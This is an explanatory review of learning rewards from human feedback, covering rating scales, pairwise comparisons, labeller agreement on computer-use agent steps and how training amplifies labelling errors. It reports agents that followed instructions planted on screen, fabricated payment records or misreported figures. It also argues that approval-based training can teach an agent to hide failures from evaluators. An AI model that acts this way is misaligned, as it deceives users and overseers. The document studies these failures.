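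The first experiment used recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car. With a discount factor of 1, which gives future feedback as much weight as immediate feedback, all 19 agents performed as badly as the test allowed. With 0.99, 18 did. But the trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have taught a more far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a grid world while it used the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as the factor rose. At 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more criticism than praise, so people seem to adapt, but many of their agents still failed.

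Changing the task so that the software sent the agent back to the start after it reached the goal, instead of ending the attempt, helped much more than the trainers' efforts to adapt. Reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise, and agents generally did well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone also found evidence that far-sighted agents can learn where the goal is rather than only the route people praised, which helps if something later blocks that route.

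### Does a finer scale help?

A labeller with only two options can't show that a perfect turn was better than an adequate one. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested whether more options help in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers judged each movement as good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. They weren't told that the second hundred clips repeated the first.

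The table shows how often people repeated their own answers. The last two columns are a rough correction for luck, which assumes that random answers would be spread evenly over the options and then applies the formula for kappa:

| Type of answer | Agreement with own earlier answer | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
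| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

People rarely gave the same number twice, but they usually came close. If we count scores within two points of each other as matching, they look about as consistent as the yes-or-no answers. Scoring also took almost no extra time, as both groups averaged about 30 minutes.

Scores on the scale varied more between people and over time than answers of good or bad did. Of the 45 people who used the scale, 27 gave significantly different scores overall in the second half of the session than in the first, compared with 15 of the 45 who answered good or bad. A 7 from one person may therefore mean the same as a 5 from another, or as a 5 from the same person ten minutes earlier.

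Yu and colleagues then trained a separate robot policy on each person's feedback using TAMER. Their filter, STEADY, sorts a person's scores into a high group and a low group and treats these as good and bad. It gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group. Policies trained on filtered scores earned an average of 4.2 points more than those trained on good-or-bad answers and 5.1 points more than those trained on unfiltered scores, on a scale that ran from −50 to 14. Scores therefore worked better than good-or-bad answers only when filtered, and slightly worse without the filter.

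*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) let people give feedback continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while the agent acted. Fifty people each spent ten minutes training agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent. A network learned to imitate their feedback and took over the training for another ten minutes. On the two harder tasks, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with reinforcement learning from the task's own reward. Averaged over all 50 people, it was up to 40 percentage points higher than with an improved version of TAMER.

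GUIDE also used the task's reward, including 10 points for finding the treasure, while the version of TAMER it was compared with had only human feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the continuous scale from that of the extra reward. Still, both studies are evidence against a general rule that people should answer from as few options as possible. A person scoring a turn doesn't have to carry it out, so an imprecise score does less harm than an imprecise steering command, as long as the software can interpret the scale.

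### How comparisons become rewards

A comparison avoids much of this calibration, because a strict labeller and a lenient one can still pick the same flight. To turn their choices into rewards, most methods use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each step of clip A. If the two clips have equal sums, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the sums differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

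The reward model starts with arbitrary predictions, and training adjusts them to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the log-loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model predicts a reward gap of 1 in favour of clip A. If the person chooses A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, pushing about 2.7 times as hard. If nine people in ten choose A, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of log 9 ≈ 2.2. When a person calls the clips equal, training moves the gap towards zero.

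People don't have to judge single steps. If clips in which the drone drifts towards a tree trunk keep losing comparisons, the network can reduce the total penalty by predicting less reward whenever that happens.

Earlier work had also learned from comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep networks on much more complex tasks. While the policy trains on rewards predicted by a reward model, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this selection made the results worse.

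For each of eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues had a contractor read a description of one or two sentences and then compare 700 pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds, or between 35 and 58 minutes per task. They compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, made by a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward under the task's own formula. On some tasks, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained directly on that formula. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's choices may give more guidance on the steps towards the goal. A formula might reward a walking robot only for its speed, while a person also favours clips in which it stays upright.

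"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that comparisons were easier for people than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning. Comparing clips took people hardly longer than comparing still images and was much more informative. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot also learned to do a backflip. There was no obvious formula for rewarding a backflip, and the labellers did not have to demonstrate one.

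### Human and synthetic labellers

Synthetic labels cost almost nothing, so researchers use them to develop most comparison methods. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether the results carry over to real people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. In a parallel set of runs, a program labelled the clips by the task's formula. The table gives the average score during each stage, where 1 matches a policy trained directly on the formula:

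| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Last 310,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well while feedback was still coming in. After the last round, policies trained on synthetic labels did better, especially at standing.

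Human labels were better in the first round, when people and the program judged identical pairs. Policies trained on the human labels scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those trained on synthetic labels. The program always picked a winner, even when both robots were thrashing on the floor, whereas people often called such clips equal. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties helped.

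They attribute the later gap to the difficulty of telling which clip is closer to the target when every clip looks roughly right. But the labellers' agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa for many labellers, rose during training from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. That would make sense if people shared an idea of good standing or walking that differed from the formula. The formula produced the synthetic labels and also scored the final policies, so any such difference counted against the human labels. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from poor judgment and how much from a different standard.

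Agreement was also a poor way to select training data. In the first round, policies trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.55 at standing and 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random selection. Only running improved, and only slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08. Pairs that people disagree on are probably useful because the reward model learns from them which differences are small.

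### What comparing cancels and what it loses

Comparisons have an advantage when an error affects both attempts equally. Suppose flight A deserves 6.5 points and flight B deserves 6. The labeller's strictness varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each judgment has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the labeller scores the flights on different days, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (2² + 0.3²)) ≈ 2.9, far larger than the true difference of 0.5. Flight A gets the higher score only 57% of the time. If the labeller compares the flights side by side, the same strictness applies to both and cancels out. The standard deviation falls to √(2 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, and the labeller picks A 88% of the time.

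Scoring both flights in one sitting would bring much the same benefit as comparing them, as long as the labeller's strictness stayed constant. Neither method cancels errors that affect only one flight. If glare hides a collision in flight A, that flight will look better than it was.

Comparisons also lose information. If both flights hit the tree, the labeller can pick the gentler crash or call them equal, but neither answer shows that both flights failed. The reward model can learn that crashing is a failure from other comparisons, in which labellers prefer safe flights to crashes, but there may be no safe flights early in training.

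People's choices can also form a cycle. A labeller might prefer flight A to B because it is faster, B to C because it keeps further from the trees, and C to A because it is smoother. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the training data contains each of these choices equally often, the reward model fits them best by giving all three flights the same reward, so it learns nothing about speed, distance or smoothness. Engineers can avoid scores by having two policies propose actions and rewarding the one whose proposal the labeller prefers. When the labeller's preferences form a cycle, the policies do best by varying their proposals.

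The most important information that comparisons leave out may be how much people prefer one behaviour to another. Suppose people prefer a fast flight to a slow one, and either to a crash. If these are worth 10, 9 and 0, a policy that flies fast but crashes 5% of the time earns 9.5 on average, which is better than always flying slowly. If a crash is worth −100 instead, the same policy earns only 4.5. The order of preference is the same in both cases, but the best policy changes from flying fast to flying slowly.

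Random errors usually harm learning, but they are useful in comparisons because the Bradley-Terry formula estimates the gap in value between two options from how often people choose the worse one. When everyone always picks a slow flight over a crash, a gap of 10 fits the data almost as well as a gap of 100. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved that if people choose by total reward and make no random errors, even an unlimited number of comparisons may not determine the best policy.

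### Using ratings as rankings

Ratings can supply some of the information that comparisons leave out, and software can use them without relying on their exact values. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes one such method, R4. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from every rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The penalty falls to zero when the order matches. The step from "bad" to "fair" need not be as large as the step from "fair" to "good".

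Ratings can also put many clips in order quickly. If a person rates 100 clips and puts 20 in each of five classes, the ratings order 4,000 pairs, while 100 comparisons directly order only 100. The 4,000 pairs aren't independent, though, and one badly misjudged clip can affect up to 80 of them.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, who each rated 100 clips in one or both of two tasks: a simulated arm reaching for a target and a one-legged robot hopping. People chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 still learned faster and reached higher rewards than an older rating method on both tasks. Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

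No one in this study made comparisons, so it doesn't show that people find ratings easier or that ratings train better policies. Kharyal and colleagues did test R4 against comparison methods in simulation. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three of six tasks and reached higher final rewards on four. They allowed the same number of ratings as comparisons, although a comparison requires a person to watch two clips. But the simulated ratings came from fixed thresholds, so they had none of the drift that Yu and colleagues found in people's scores.

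### What people are judging

To learn from a choice, the software also needs an assumption about what the person was judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected during each clip, and most later work does the same. Knox and colleagues use two clips of a car near a brick wall to illustrate the problem with this assumption. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

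Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by regret, which measures how far the car's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the car could still earn from that point. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. In the first clip, the car starts safe, with V = 0, and ends when a crash is certain, with V = −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the second, even the best driving would cost a scrape, so V starts at −5. The car pays the 5 and ends safe, and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. If people compare total reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will choose the first clip more than 99% of the time. If they compare regret, it predicts that they will almost always choose the second.

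In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and reward models that assumed regret led to better policies. But people can judge by regret only if they recognise good decisions, which is harder in a task they don't know well. Luck can also give a poor decision an excellent outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the labelling interface can influence which they choose.

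*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the software treats their judgements as based on total reward. The network then learns a score for how each action compares with the best one, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. If the scores were exact, an agent that maximised their sum would still behave well. However, comparing clips of equal length can't show whether the network has added a constant to every step's score, because the constant cancels out. If it has added 0.1, the best actions earn a small reward at every step, and the agent may circle forever instead of finishing, as it did when trainers mostly praised it.

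Regret compares behaviour with the best possible, whereas COACH compares it with what the agent does now. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead judge by what they expect the agent to manage after training. In the earlier drone example, the fast flight is worth 10, the slow flight 9 and a crash −100, so flying fast is better only if the trained drone crashes on fewer than one fast flight in 110. A labeller who expects one crash in a thousand fast flights should choose the fast clip, and one who expects a crash in every fifty should choose the slow clip, even if they both care about the same things.

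Dandekar and colleagues tested whether expectations change people's choices. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution significantly more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the study doesn't show which video changed people's choices.

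In simulations with synthetic labels, the agent did best at three of the four levels of randomness tested when the labels were based on the correct level. When it never moved at random, it earned 7.9 with correctly based labels, but only 3.5 with labels based on half its moves being random. When half its moves were random, it earned −7.4 with correctly based labels and −8.5 with labels based on perfect control, because it learned from the latter to walk too close to a cliff.

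Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Early in training, though, the agent may perform much worse than it eventually will. Labellers who see a drone hit every second tree may prefer it to fly slowly, which a better-trained drone wouldn't need to do.

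## Can people judge the steps of a software agent?

Software agents operate a computer through clicks, key presses and commands, which their logs record exactly. A person judging these steps doesn't have to steer anything or react in time, and can study a screenshot for as long as they like. People agree closely about what a click was for, but much less about whether the agent did a good job, because that often depends on something that isn't on the screen at that moment. The difficulty of continuous control is therefore not the only source of bad labels.

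### How often labellers agree

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators the narrow question of whether each of 2,264 actions in a data set called MisActBench belonged to the task at all. An action counted as on-task if it served the user's instruction, had no unauthorised consequences and could plausibly help, even if it was slow, exploratory or unsuccessful. The annotators sorted all other actions into three groups: obeying malicious instructions planted on the screen, doing harm by mistake and straying from the task. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.84.

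Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked more of their labellers in *OSWorld-Pro*. Each of their 305 tasks consists of about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. For every step, an annotator stated which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours, or over four minutes each, whereas Christiano and colleagues' labellers compared two clips in a few seconds.

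Researchers more often ask only whether the whole task succeeded. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that experts who labelled 1,302 attempts for AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. For their own data set, CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators and asked them separately about the outcome and about how well the agent had worked. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had graduate students in AI check attempts against a list of requirements.

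In *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026), two AI researchers read 185 attempts and marked which of five failures remained unresolved at the end: losing track of the current stage, misjudging the result of an action, repeating something that hadn't worked, recovering badly, and stopping without enough evidence of success.

| Question | Labellers | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is this step aimed at? (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Trained annotator and reviewer | 305 tasks | kappa 0.987 |
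| Did the step complete the subgoal? | Same | Same | kappa 0.940 |
| Did the step make progress? | Same | Same | kappa 0.869 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | Same | Same | kappa 0.847 |
| Was the action off-task? (Ning and colleagues) | Three annotators | 2,264 actions | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| Did the whole task succeed? (AgentRewardBench) | Experts | Benchmark of 1,302 attempts | 89.3% |
| Did the whole task succeed? (Hu and colleagues) | Graduate students in AI | 30% of the attempts by three agents | 89.2% to 98.6%; kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
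| Did the whole task succeed? (Rosset and colleagues) | Outside annotators | 103 attempts | 79.6%; kappa 0.57 |
| Did the agent work well? | Same | Same | 72.8%; kappa 0.45 |
| Did any of five failures occur? (Li and colleagues) | Two AI researchers | 185 attempts | 87.6%; kappa 0.75 |
| Exactly which failures occurred? | Same | Same | 63.2% |

Ranking the questions by these numbers would be a mistake because some of the numbers are percentages, others are kappas, and both can depend on how common each answer is. Suppose two labellers are deciding whether actions are off-task, and each independently misjudges 4% of them. They will agree on 92% of actions, however many are off-task. But their kappa will be 0.84 if 44% of the actions are off-task, as in MisActBench, and 0.30 if only 2% are, which might be closer to ordinary use.

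MisActBench contains so many off-task actions because Ning and colleagues deliberately included them. They kept attempts in which a planted attack had succeeded, and inserted unrelated subgoals, such as deleting a file, into others. Before the three labellers began, an experienced annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. The 0.84 is good evidence that people can recognise a clear departure from the task, but subtle departures in everyday work could be harder to recognise.

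Percentages can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues' study reports 98.6% agreement, but its agent completes only about 5% of tasks when it starts afresh, and the study's kappa of 0.86 implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't guarantee that their verdicts are correct. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it chose a picture of a phone screen. This was one person applying different guidelines to a small sample, but eight in 30 is a large share given that the original annotators agreed nine times in ten.

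### Naming the failure

Li and colleagues' two researchers agreed on each label for 85% to 92% of attempts. They chose identical sets of labels less often, because a single difference makes two sets disagree. Of the five labels, they agreed most on repetition (kappa 0.79), which is visible in the log, and least on misjudged results (0.62), where a labeller must infer what the agent treated as true.

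One researcher marked misjudged results in 22% of attempts and the other in 31%. For bad recoveries, the first marked 28% and the second 18%. They seem to have differed over where one category ends and the next begins, more than to have been careless, and a third labeller would draw the boundary differently again. Longer lists of categories probably increase this disagreement. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, two members of the team (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classified 20 sentences describing what agents do. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for ten broad kinds of behaviour and 0.72 for the finer kinds within them, though 20 sentences are too few for a firm conclusion.

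### What makes a step hard to judge

An agent using a computer usually has several good next steps. It can rename a file from a menu, with a keyboard shortcut or by typing a command, so two labellers who each write down the best next step may disagree although both are right. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether an action could reasonably serve the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the disagreement by fixing the subgoals in advance and leaving out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on each other. Even then, "progress" can be ambiguous. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, labellers can reasonably disagree about whether it made progress.

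Some mistakes also can't be seen in any single step. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent believed it had started a command in a terminal, although the terminal was idle, and waited 96 times in a row for the command to finish. Waiting once is sensible, so a labeller who sees each step separately would have to pick the point at which waiting became a mistake.

The consequences of an action may appear much later. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed attempts by six agents at long office tasks, often across several applications. Execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value, caused only 19% of the failures. The rest came from misreading the situation, planning badly, or stopping too early or too late. These errors produced no warning on the screen and went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step.

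In one attempt, the agent had to audit a user's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges instead. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. A labeller who judged only the later step would see the agent correctly copying a number from a memo. Discrete actions make it easy to see exactly what the agent did, but to judge this step the labeller needs to know whether the number was true.

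The evidence may also be on one screenshot among dozens. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. Every click was correct, and the agent opened the right research paper, but it reported an improvement of 6.2% when the paper's summary gave 2.8%. To catch the error, an annotator had to find the one screenshot with the figure on it and compare it with the final answer. Background knowledge can also mislead annotators. One admitted accepting a list of services at a parcel shop because it sounded like what such shops offer, although no screenshot showed those services.

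An agent can fail through no fault of its own, for example because a website requires a login that the user never supplied or a product has sold out. Rosset and colleagues told labellers not to penalise the agent's work for such obstacles, but to penalise it for giving up after a single failed attempt. These cases are hard to distinguish because a labeller often can't tell whether something is impossible or the agent just hasn't found it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a menu option that might be in an unopened submenu. Of their four questions, the one about feasibility had the lowest kappa, a measure of agreement between raters.

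### Finding the step that caused the failure

A label that identifies the decisive mistake would be very useful. Hu and colleagues call this mistake the root-cause step and define it as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task. To identify it, the labeller has to judge whether the agent could still have completed the task just before it took the action. This may require reading the whole record, checking files and databases, and ruling out earlier mistakes that turned out not to matter. Some failures may not have a root-cause step. In 13% of the failures, the agent reached its limit on the number of actions, and it isn't obvious which action to blame for that.

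The students' agreement of up to 98.6% was on whether the task was completed, so it doesn't show that two people would pick the same step as the root cause. The annotators had unusually good conditions for finding the root cause, though. They knew the requirements and could see how each attempt ended, and the software could restore the computer to its original state and replay the recorded actions to confirm that the error appeared.

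Hu and colleagues' next experiment gives indirect evidence that the labels were useful. They put agents back into 2,250 situations at or after a root-cause step and asked them to finish the task. The agents succeeded in 102 cases with no help, in 145 when told that some earlier step contained an error, and in 226 when told the step, the application and the type of error. The location clearly helped, although a label a few steps off might have helped nearly as much. Knowing where the error was usually wasn't enough to repair it, since the agents still failed 90% of the time.

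### When labellers see a machine's verdict

In CUAVerifierBench, people checked their answers against an automated judge called the Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues. The judge uses a language model to list criteria for the task, find the screenshots relevant to each criterion and score the attempt. The researchers tested it on 106 attempts at web tasks, most of which had two outside annotators. The annotators first practised on ten attempts with known answers.

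The annotators gave separate labels for process and outcome. For the outcome, they decided whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For the process, they gave points for each criterion:

process score = points earned / points available

A criterion for a fallback counts only if the agent needed the fallback, such as buying ordinary blueberries because the organic ones had sold out. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

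People agreed less about process than about outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average. When Rosset and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success, the two annotators agreed only 69% of the time. Agreement was high in OSWorld-Pro, but its annotators had a different kind of question to answer. They compared one step with one item on a checked list, whereas a process score combines many such judgments with an opinion about how much each shortcoming matters.

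After giving their verdicts, the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasons, and could change their minds. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected clear oversights. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, and the annotator passed it, but the verifier's output identified a cheaper car in the same list of results.

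A person who changes their verdict no longer stands by the first one, but the second isn't necessarily right. They may have accepted an explanation because it sounded confident or because checking it takes effort. This study can't separate these possibilities from real corrections, because it had no group of annotators who were shown a deliberately wrong verdict and none who were asked to look again without being shown a verdict.

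The direction of the changes proves little either. The verifier had rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators judged successful before seeing its output, but had accepted only 5% of those they judged failures. In almost every disagreement, therefore, an annotator who deferred to the verifier would switch to "failure". When the annotator and the verifier had both missed an error, nothing prompted the annotator to look again.

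The annotators' agreement with each other hardly improved. On outcomes it rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The annotators gave more verdicts of failure, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%, more than enough to account for the gain. On process, the percentage didn't change. If the explanations had simply revealed facts that both annotators were missing, we might expect the annotators to agree more after reading them.

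Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For this set of attempts, they compare its kappa of 0.58 with a range of 0.53 to 0.57 between people. But the 0.58 is based on labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Against the labels they gave independently, its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people. On a second set of 140 attempts, labelled in-house, the verifier reached 0.64, though its developers had refined it against those labels. The verifier may well be more careful than the annotators, as the Porsche example suggests, but labels it has influenced can't show whether it is.

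### Labelling steps or outcomes

Having people label individual steps developed as a practice in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM-800K, a large set of labels on the steps of worked solutions, which can show where a solution first goes wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues modelled OSWorld-Pro on it but note that computer tasks are more open-ended. Computer steps are also harder to label because a click may depend on a file last opened 40 steps earlier, while everything needed to check a line of algebra is on the page.

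Labeling only the outcome takes less work than labeling each step, and it measures what the user cares about. But an agent that fails at the first of nine subgoals gets the same label as one that fails at the last. An outcome label can also hide poor work in a successful attempt. In one OSWorld-Pro attempt, the model Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal, so an outcome label would have marked the attempt a success, even though the model at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

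Each kind of label would train an agent differently on the subscription audit. An outcome label counts against every step, including the 13 before the mistake. Labels based on whether each step was reasonable given the information the agent had would count against step 14 but in favor of much of what followed, including copying the false figures into the post. A root-cause label identifies step 14 but doesn't show how to recover later. None of these labels is wrong, but they measure different things, and an engineer who mixes them without keeping track will train on contradictory signals.

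Rosset and colleagues judge each part of an attempt by what the agent knew at the time. In one example, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's fortune correctly. Under their rules, it loses points for picking the wrong person but keeps the points for the lookup, and the outcome counts as a failure. That seems right for training, since the lookup itself was sound. But an agent can then collect most of the points for an answer that is useless to the user, so the outcome label is still needed.

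Language models can take over part of this labelling. The best one that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested was right 94.1% of the time about whether a subgoal had been completed, close to the human reviewers' 95.6%. It labelled the whole data set for about $250. But on feasibility it scored 62 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy called macro-F1, compared with 92 for people. It was weakest on feasibility and progress, the two questions on which people agreed least.

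For some tasks, software can also locate the root cause of a failure. Hu and colleagues built practice tasks in which a program computes the correct value at every stage, then compared failed attempts with those values to find the first uncorrected mistake. They collected 8,577 successful recoveries from such failures and trained a model on them. The model then recovered from 10.3% of its own earlier failures, up from 0.35%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work left the figure at 0.35%. This is a strong reason to want data on what follows a mistake, but a program could check every intermediate answer in these tasks, and where that isn't possible, someone still has to find the mistake.

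### What a habitual yes is worth

Everyday use produces another kind of step label. Many agents ask permission before they run a command, delete a file or pay for something, and the user answers yes or no. Rosset and colleagues count stopping just before an unauthorised purchase as correct behaviour. Developers get the users' answers for free, and each answer refers to one specific action, but an approval doesn't always mean that the action was right.

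How much an approval reveals depends on whether the user read the request. Suppose 5% of the requested actions are mistakes, and a user who reads a request catches 80% of mistakes and never refuses a good action. If the user reads every request, they approve all the good actions and a fifth of the bad ones:

| | Reads every request | Reads one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests approved | 96% | 99.6% |
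| Chance that an approved action is good | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| Chance that a refused action is bad | 100% | 100% |

Before the user answered, an action already had a 95% chance of being good. The careful user's approval removes most of the remaining doubt, while the habitual user's raises that chance by less than half a percentage point. A refusal from either user is equally informative, but the habitual user refuses only a tenth as often. Thousands of habitual approvals don't make up for this if users all fail to check the same kinds of request, such as long commands that are tedious to decipher.

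An approval rate of 99.6% could come from the user who reads one request in ten or from an attentive user whose agent rarely makes mistakes. Developers could tell them apart by inserting harmless requests that anyone who reads them should refuse, and counting how many people approve them. Response time is a rougher guide, since someone who approves a ten-line command within half a second can't have read it.

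Even a careful approval may be a weaker judgment than a training algorithm treats it as. The user has allowed the action, not judged it the best next step, and has done so before seeing the result. The annotators who passed the Porsche search had the complete record and as much time as they wanted, but a user who approves step 14 of an audit sees a single plausible request. If that step is a mistake of the kind that Hu and colleagues found most often, nothing on the screen will look wrong until long after the approval.

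## Which human errors does training amplify?

How much training amplifies human errors depends less on their number than on whether some kinds of behaviour attract more mistaken approval than others. If users approve bad commands without reading them, an agent trained on thousands of these approvals may learn to issue more of the commands that users fail to check. Mistakes that labellers make at random can instead average out during training.

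### When more labellers help

Suppose five labellers judge whether a robot has folded a towel properly, and each is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 labellers, it rises to 98%. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%.

Real errors are often a mixture of shared and independent ones. Suppose the camera angle fools everyone on 20% of the towels, and on the rest each labeller errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right on only 79% of towels, and adding more labellers cannot raise this above 80%.

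People can make the same error without talking to each other. If a glossy fabric gives each labeller a 60% chance of mistaking a bad fold for a good one, a majority of five will be wrong on about 68% of those folds, and a majority of 25 on about 85%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could also cause shared errors by shifting many labellers' preferences in the same direction. The paper proposes ways to test for this but does not measure it.

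Random errors also leave the order of two behaviours intact. Suppose people prefer the better of two attempts with probability p, and slips reverse a fraction f of their answers. The share of recorded answers that favour the better attempt is then

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2f)

This share stays above 0.5 as long as p > 0.5 and f < 0.5. If p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, for example, the share falls from 90% to 74%. A reward model trained on these answers will underestimate the gap between the attempts, but it will still score the right one higher.

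### How hidden failures reverse a ranking

An error that depends on the agent's behaviour can make the worse of two agents look better. Suppose people always notice when agent A fails, but half of agent B's failures look like successes:

| | Real successes | Unnoticed failures | Noticed failures | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Agent B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

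Training on approval will favour B. B gets more approval than A once people miss more than a quarter of B's failures. If people instead misjudged a random 20% of all attempts, A would get 62% approval and B 56%, so training would still favour A, the better agent.

An agent can raise its approval rate by one percentage point by turning one noticed failure in every hundred attempts into a real success. It gains just as much by turning that failure into one the evaluators don't notice. Because both changes earn the same reward, training will reinforce whichever the agent happens to make first. If hiding a failure is easier than avoiding it, the agent will often learn to hide it.

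### Reward over-optimisation

Most systems train on a reward model's scores, and the reward model adds its own mistakes to those of the labellers. In reward over-optimisation, these scores keep rising while the quality of the behaviour levels off or falls. This can happen even when the reward model is nearly always right, because training favours behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

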